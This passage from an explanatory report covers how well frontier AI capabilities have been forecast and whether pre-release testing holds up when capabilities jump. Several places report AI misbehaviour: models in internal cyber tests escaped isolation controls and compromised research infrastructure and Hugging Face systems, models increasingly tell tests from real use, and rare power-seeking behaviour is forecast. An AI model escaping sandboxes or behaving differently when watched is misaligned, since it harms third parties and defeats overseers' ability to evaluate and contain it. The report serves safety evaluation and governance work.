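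That tolerance is generous, since a share of 96% means that 4% of models beat the curve, twice as many as intended. On this measure, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The main test also covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier data, so it shows that the curves held up over time but gives little evidence about larger models. In mathematics, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so curves fitted to older models were too low.

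### The cost compared with a ladder

Bhagia and colleagues used at most about 5.6×10²¹ FLOP to train their ladder. Testing twelve 70-billion-parameter models on 10 million tokens of questions would take roughly 300 times less compute, about 1.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter for each token.

Ruan and colleagues found that 12 models chosen to cover a wide range of capabilities gave nearly the same curves for GSM8K as all 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 models.

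A developer choosing between datasets or designs still has to train some models, because public models can't be used to predict what a new recipe will do. Ruan and colleagues accept that their method mainly suits questions about post-training. A ladder also shares its recipe with the target, which removes many of the differences between public families, but it provides few models to fit. When Ruan and colleagues fitted scores to compute within one family, they usually needed at least five models, and even then the results were erratic. The fits for Qwen1.5 and OPT each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

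### Reasoning models

The models in the 2024 study came before the reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, repeated the analysis with 84 newer models, at least 51 of them reasoning models, and 133 benchmarks, including agent tasks. Developers and evaluators had published scores for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. The best predictions of the missing scores used two underlying factors, one for general capability and one that separates kinds of task, such as programming from competition mathematics.

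Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation wherever the scores are complete. This evidence is weaker because the complete blocks of data are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, which can differ along at most five components.

With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. Different testing software can change a score by more than five points, so part of that error may come from the data. In a stricter test on 27 models, the predictions used only scores from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of this improvement is artificial, because the median includes each known score as an error of zero. For a model with 31 published scores, ten of them known, the median is the sixth-smallest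 of the 21 real errors.

Reasoning models were easier to predict than others. Predictions were worse when the data contained no similar model, no closely related benchmark or no recent models. So the approach is least reliable for a model unlike any before it, when a forecast would be most useful. Patel and colleagues also object that such methods need many models with scores well above the minimum, which new and difficult tasks rarely have.

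### What the shared factor can hide

Public models differ in data, design, size and post-training all at once, so a good fit doesn't explain why a score rises. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives its largest weight to a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. Ten more points on that test would raise the predicted accuracy from 50% to 97%, while a better score on a similar English test would lower it. These weights reflect which abilities happened to occur together in the models of the time, rather than any effect of understanding pronouns on subtraction. A developer could break the pattern by training on different data.

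Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on text written by other models, show how much one family can differ from the rest. Phi-1.5 matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because the compute figure for Phi-1.5 leaves out the compute used to generate its training text. On the multilingual pronoun test, Phi-1.5 scored 51%, against 75% for Llama 2.

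Contamination or training aimed at a benchmark would also distort the measure of capability. In the formula for unscrambling words, ten extra points on HellaSwag from either source would raise a forecast from 50% to 64%. Ruan and colleagues say their assumptions don't allow for such distortion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found no clear sign of contamination in frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME problems, but that is only one test.

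Kearns (2026) objects in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size. Principal component analysis also treats all variation in the scores as capability, including variation caused by errors in the benchmarks. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, capabilities affect scores, and scores are subject to measurement error. This model predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately. The objection matters most for understanding what a benchmark measures. A stand-in for size can still be useful for forecasting, and Ruan and colleagues' components predicted scores better than size did.

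Time can also create a shared factor. If developers improve two unrelated skills every year, newer models will score higher on both, and the scores will be strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) therefore removed the effect of release date before looking for factors. The factors it found were still strongly correlated, so time doesn't explain all of the overlap.

A general factor can be real and still fail to predict a specific ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates general capability from what is specific to each benchmark, and finds that model size had no significant effect on the part specific to instruction following. Gains in that part seemed to come almost entirely from tuning. Suppose 99 benchmarks rise and fall together and one more measures a skill that depends on a particular kind of training. The shared factor could explain nearly all the variation in scores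 across the 100 benchmarks and still not help predict that skill.

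## How well have frontier capabilities been predicted in advance?

Most of the accuracy figures given so far come from backtests, in which researchers hide the scores of existing models and then try to predict them. Backtests make it easy to settle on a formula or set of tasks that happens to work. Forecasts recorded before anyone knows the result are a harder test, and far fewer of them exist.

### GPT-4

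OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, both based on smaller models trained in a similar way. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used the same kind of power law as Henighan and colleagues, with compute C in place of model size. The prediction was very accurate, even though no model in the fit had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

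The second forecast was about HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems. For a given group of problems, OpenAI assumed that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

and fitted α and k to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

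OpenAI left the hardest problems out of its GPT-4 forecast because it could not estimate very low pass rates. But problems that small models almost never solve are the ones on which a large model might show a new ability, so the forecast provides little evidence about breakthroughs. OpenAI also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rates, whereas people usually quote the ordinary average. Two problems with pass rates of 30% each have the same average logarithm as two with 90% and 10%, although the ordinary averages are 30% and 50%. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole test but gives no forecast of that figure.

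OpenAI also gives Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the inverse scaling contest, as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. PaLM's results in 2022 had shown that such reversals happen, but not how to predict them.

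### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Another way to forecast is to ask people. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. For the competition problems in MATH, they predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. For MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on classifying images altered to fool the model.

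The MATH forecast was much too low because Google published Minerva, the version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so if Google had published Minerva a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high. PaLM scored 8.8% at its largest size, so a bigger model alone would not have produced Minerva's jump. A forecast based on compute would probably have missed it too.

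The forecasters were not alone in underestimating progress on MATH. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that they expected a score above 50% even by 2025. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which might explain the error on MMLU, but Eli Lifland, who had made forecasts for the contest, thought it very unlikely to explain the error on MATH.

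Some forecasters did much better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH (69.6%) and the 66th for MMLU, and that the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. On Hypermind, the median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5% in mid-2022, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record) initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, which AI systems passed a year early. Two questions are too few to establish who forecasts well, as Steinhardt says, but people who followed the field closely did have an advantage.

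### Agents at the start of 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted AI agents' benchmark scores for January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their two-stage method starts from a model's release date instead of its compute. A straight line predicts the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. An S-shaped curve then predicts the benchmark score from that rating.

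An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and highly tuned ones.

At around the same time, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The table shows both forecasts alongside the best scores at the end of 2025. Cybench consists of professional hacking challenges. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, where the starting code scores 0 and matching a human expert scores 1.

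| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two figures from Pimpale and colleagues are for highly tuned agents. Their forecasts for simple agents were 54% and 55%, but we can't check these against the best public scores. For RE-Bench, they had no data from highly tuned agents, so their forecast of 0.73 was conservative from the start. The actual RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

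Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models, and warned that this might make their forecasts too low. This plausibly explains the low forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench, but their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. They expected agents to match the human expert on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it happened. The actual date fell within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of nearly eight years is too wide to help a safety team much.

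The survey's forecasts were more accurate for RE-Bench and almost exact for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Some of the forecasters already knew the scores of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The group was also unusual. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

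### Time horizons

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, which limits how much progress a forecaster can predict on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no maximum, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds half the time.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a trend that would lead to somewhat under 20 hours by year-end, but Cotra raised the figure because recent progress might have been faster. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast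 would then be correct only if horizons doubled just once more in the remaining ten months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The estimate of 12 hours is weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would have been barely better than the previous model. Cotra had better evidence in the individual results. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the test's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. But once a model can solve nearly all of a test's tasks, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100, so it may never be clear which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer.

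METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress was uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

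Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from the period when models were making the easier increase would, on its own, have overestimated later progress. In 2026, whatever sped up progress evidently outweighed this effect.

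### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The index had risen in a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, at a level the trend would have reached in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

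Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI drew its trend line after the model appeared, so the line isn't strictly a failed forecast. Pimpale and colleagues, however, forecast in advance that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval beginning in April 2026. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark by that month, at least eight months before their central estimate.

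The index mostly measures exploiting known flaws. Nobody had a good benchmark for finding new ones, and the other evidence is hard to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

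### Compute and date

The forecasts for GPT-4, like Meta's for Llama 3 and those for the OLMo models, used compute and a fixed recipe to predict what a particular training run would produce. Forecasts by date predict what the best model in the world will be able to do on a given date, which depends on how much developers spend and what they invent in the meantime.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested both on 38 public models from many developers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the best models. The general capability score is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues.

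| Middle step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better in both two-stage versions, probably because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. The test periods were short, some only two months, so forecasts for a whole year may have larger errors. Forecasting by date also assumes that developers continue to scale up at the usual rate. If one of them suddenly trains a much larger model, the forecast will be too low even if the relation between compute and capability hasn't changed. Epoch AI's index can't show whether this happened with Mythos Preview, because it compares models by date alone.

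Aggregate measures have followed smoother trends than single tests. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, the Arena rating and the general capability score both rose almost linearly with date and with the logarithm of compute. David Owen's 2024 study similarly found that compute predicted average performance on a set of tasks much better than performance on individual ones. But a steady average doesn't determine the score on any one test. The record on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, so being seven months ahead of trend would have added about 27 points that year. On a test where scores were already near the maximum, the same lead would have added almost nothing.

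### Were forecasters usually too slow?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts for two benchmarks were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but the record had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models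 reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still seemed on track in October.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of those problems by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

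According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts and superforecasters on the same panel both raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026. In August, Cotra (2026) revisited ten predictions about specific achievements and estimated in *Hurtling through 2026* that they were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics but only roughly on schedule in making short films, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding by itself.

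Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. Two of its co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author had thought it plausible that the 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. When it didn't, the author predicted a doubling about every 170 days, with a horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, that implies about five hours in February 2026, which was too low, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours.

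Most of the capability forecasts that missed were therefore too low, but their errors are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a hundred people extend the same trend and progress speeds up, all hundred forecasts will be too low because of a single surprise. Raising every forecast to correct for this would be risky, because they would all be too high if progress slowed.

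### Benchmarks and real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference.

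The two numbers are for different kinds of work, so a large gap isn't surprising. METR (2026) had already noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. The 80% standard may also exaggerate the gap, as Naam acknowledges, because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

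Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which is more damaging to the forecasts than a constant gap would be. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be about five doublings behind the benchmark, or two and a half years at two doublings a year, and a forecaster could add that delay. No fixed delay will correct the forecast if the gap keeps widening, though four months of data from one company can't establish that it will.

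### What developers publish

Developers are best placed to forecast capabilities because they know the compute and the training recipe and can train small models first. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to record predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. Most of the later forecasts described here came from outsiders. Pimpale and colleagues had to use release dates partly because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models.

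The few forecasts that developers publish may give too favourable an impression. Suppose a developer forecasts results on eight benchmarks, and each forecast has a 30% chance of being very accurate. If the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one forecast will be very accurate, and the developer could publish only that one. Meta showed its Llama 3 forecast for a single benchmark. The forecasts for the OLMo models are more informative because Bhagia and colleagues published forecasts for eight benchmarks, including two that were wrong by about ten points.

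According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Anthropic appears to be the only AI company to have officially predicted when very powerful AI will arrive. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The prediction does not include a specific test, so people may disagree about whether it came true.

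## Can testing before release be relied on if capabilities jump?

Developers of frontier models manage dangerous capabilities mainly by testing for them. They decide in advance which capabilities would call for stronger protection, test each new model for them, and release it only with safeguards that match the results. One such capability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is being able to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often they succeed. If the model helps a lot, the developer may block requests for such help, restrict access to the model, or guard its parameters more closely against theft.

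The argument that abrupt capabilities undermine this strategy has four premises:

- A model can gain a dangerous capability between one test and the next.
- Evaluators may not know that they should look for it.
- A model can do harm before release, during training or when staff use it.
- Safeguards take longer to build than a sudden improvement allows.

### Testing the finished model

Testing before release can be relied on despite a jump if evaluators measure the right capability in the finished model. If one model solves 2% of the problems in a hacking test and its successor solves 70%, the developer will be surprised, but will see the result before any customer can use the new model.

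The clearest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was well ahead of the trend. Anthropic recognised the improvement before general release, and in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could respond to the improvement without forecasting it, but only if it was willing to withhold a finished product. Withholding the model could not stop other developers from reaching the same level.

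If capabilities grow gradually, the case for testing is stronger still. Each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so the developer already has months of experience with a similar model, and a modest margin below the danger level is enough. There is good evidence for part of this. Aggregate measures of capability have followed fairly smooth trends, and developers can prepare when they see a threshold approaching. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). For capabilities with established tests, such as exploiting known software flaws, testing the finished model probably makes it unlikely that a developer will unknowingly release a dangerous model.

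"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) supports relying on testing before release only where someone measures a quantity that changes smoothly with scale for the dangerous task itself. Nobody has such a measure for planning a biological attack.

### How much time a trend leaves

Gradual progress can also leave too little time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A developer might need a year to build a safeguard and start when a dangerous capability is a year away on the old trend. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, models will have that capability after about six months.

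Effective compute gives another way to estimate the time available. It adjusts training compute for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having twice the compute. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

In the curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted, accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 10% to 90% over about a sixfold increase in compute, measured in a way that largely adjusts for efficiency. If compute measured this way grew ninefold a year, that increase would take about ten months. At 81-fold growth, it would take about five months, and a developer that released a model every six months might see the whole rise in accuracy between one release and the next.

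### Harm before release

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model's earlier use inside the company, and the test itself can cause harm. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that evaluators could measure the full cyber risk, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

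Internal use can also reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The case shows that a developer may first learn what a model can do while staff are using it, although these were failures of behaviour and don't show that an ability appeared abruptly.

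OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, the company keeps models in closed computing environments called sandboxes. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It also concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

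Anthropic's policy also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than any model it has publicly analysed. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

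### Capabilities nobody tests for

Evaluators can miss a capability that nobody has thought of, even if it develops gradually. The frameworks deal with this by starting from the harm. A developer worried about biological weapons can test whether a model helps with them without knowing how it might do so. Broad benchmarks offer some further protection because abilities tend to improve together. So a model that is far ahead of its predecessors in programming and science deserves closer study, whatever the specific tests find.

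Building a good test can take longer than building the next model. According to CSET, researchers did not finish designing and running trials of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks until nearly a year after its release. CSET also notes that an evaluation can usually show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Even if an expert spends a week trying and failing to get a model to explain something dangerous, an automated search may still find a prompt that works.

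Developers still need evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) observes that companies justify their releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk, and argues that the tests that can provide this limit are running out. If a model fails a very hard hacking test, that is good evidence that it can't carry out a serious attack. Once models pass the test, it no longer sets an upper limit. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous in practice either, so developers have to rely on expert judgement and slower, more expensive trials.

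The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues also warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected even when evaluators have the right test.

### Improvements after the test

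A model can become more capable after evaluators have finished testing it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work as an agent, and choosing the best of several answers. To compare them, it estimates each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a model of the same kind would need five times the training compute to score 55% with the old prompt, the gain is 5.

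Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. Any further training a technique required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a gain of 5 is equivalent to a year of scaling, and a gain of 20 to almost two. The estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helps with mathematics may not help with another task. Gains from several techniques won't necessarily multiply when the techniques are combined.

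A more recent estimate covers every source of improvement except lower pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Much of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and a careful developer would test the model again afterward. But when the parameters are public, other people can train the model further with no obligation to test it.

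Evaluators can reduce the problem by trying hard to bring out a model's abilities before release. This effort can change the results a lot, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-Bench Verified showed. But evaluators can't try techniques that haven't been invented yet, so a test result needs a margin for later improvement or an expiry date.

### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

A model may also do something so rarely that it never happens in a test but happens often in public use. If one request in a million produces dangerous instructions, a test with 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 cases daily.

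Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. Most requests have a negligible probability, so the method concentrates on the highest values. They found that the upper end of the distribution followed a regular pattern, which can be written as

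share of requests with a probability above p ≈ K (−ln p)^c

where K and c are constants fitted to the riskiest requests in the test. The riskiest of n requests is the one for which this share is about 1/n, so its −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. In this invented example, it halves each time.

| Requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Probability of the behaviour |
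|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 18% |

Even the riskiest request in a test of 1,000 looks harmless, but a million requests will probably include one that produces the behaviour about a fifth of the time. The formula has the same form as the one Hu, Liu and colleagues used for pass rates, except that the number of requests increases instead of the size of the model.

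Jones and colleagues forecast model behaviours, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempting to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works will find the requests that trigger harmful behaviour much faster. The method also can't predict what a larger model will be able to do, only how a finished model will behave in wider use.

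### Test intervals, safety margins and required forecasts

The first safety frameworks called for tests at fixed increases in effective compute, including during training, to catch jumps in capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) set the interval at a doubling, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. The protection this gives depends on how steeply the capability rises. The table applies these intervals to two of the curves from Ruan and colleagues, for a model that scored 10% on its last test.

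| Increase in effective compute between tests | Next score on three-digit subtraction | Next score on two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 38% | 18% |
| 4 times | 77% | 30% |
| 6 times | 90% | 39% |

Testing at any of the intervals would give some warning for multiplication, but a model could go from failing most subtraction problems to solving most of them between two tests a factor of four apart in scale.

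Anthropic's first policy therefore added a safety margin, aiming to set the alarm about six times below the danger level in effective compute. Because this margin was wider than the fourfold interval between tests, training could continue during evaluation. But a model could test just below the alarm, grow almost fourfold before the next test, and then gain the equivalent of another factor of five from a new prompting technique. The combined increase would be almost 20-fold, well beyond the margin. The tests every three months were meant to catch such techniques, but they could do so only after someone had discovered them.

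The current frameworks rely less on fixed formulas. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In the third version of its framework (2025), Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

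eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control before it deploys a model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do.

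The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, which they can define by time or training compute. They also agree to leave a margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. They must estimate when they expect to build a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, giving a range or probability distribution and their reasons.

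Requiring a company to forecast capabilities makes it think about safeguards early, but doesn't make the forecast accurate, and forecasts of dangerous capabilities have only a short track record. Often a developer can justify only a wide range. If it expects to reach the next capability tier in anywhere from four months to three years, it should have safeguards ready within four months.

None of these rules helps if the developer releases the model anyway. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't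 promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing models that can automate AI research. The argument has some force, but under the new policy a bad test result no longer leads automatically to a pause.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

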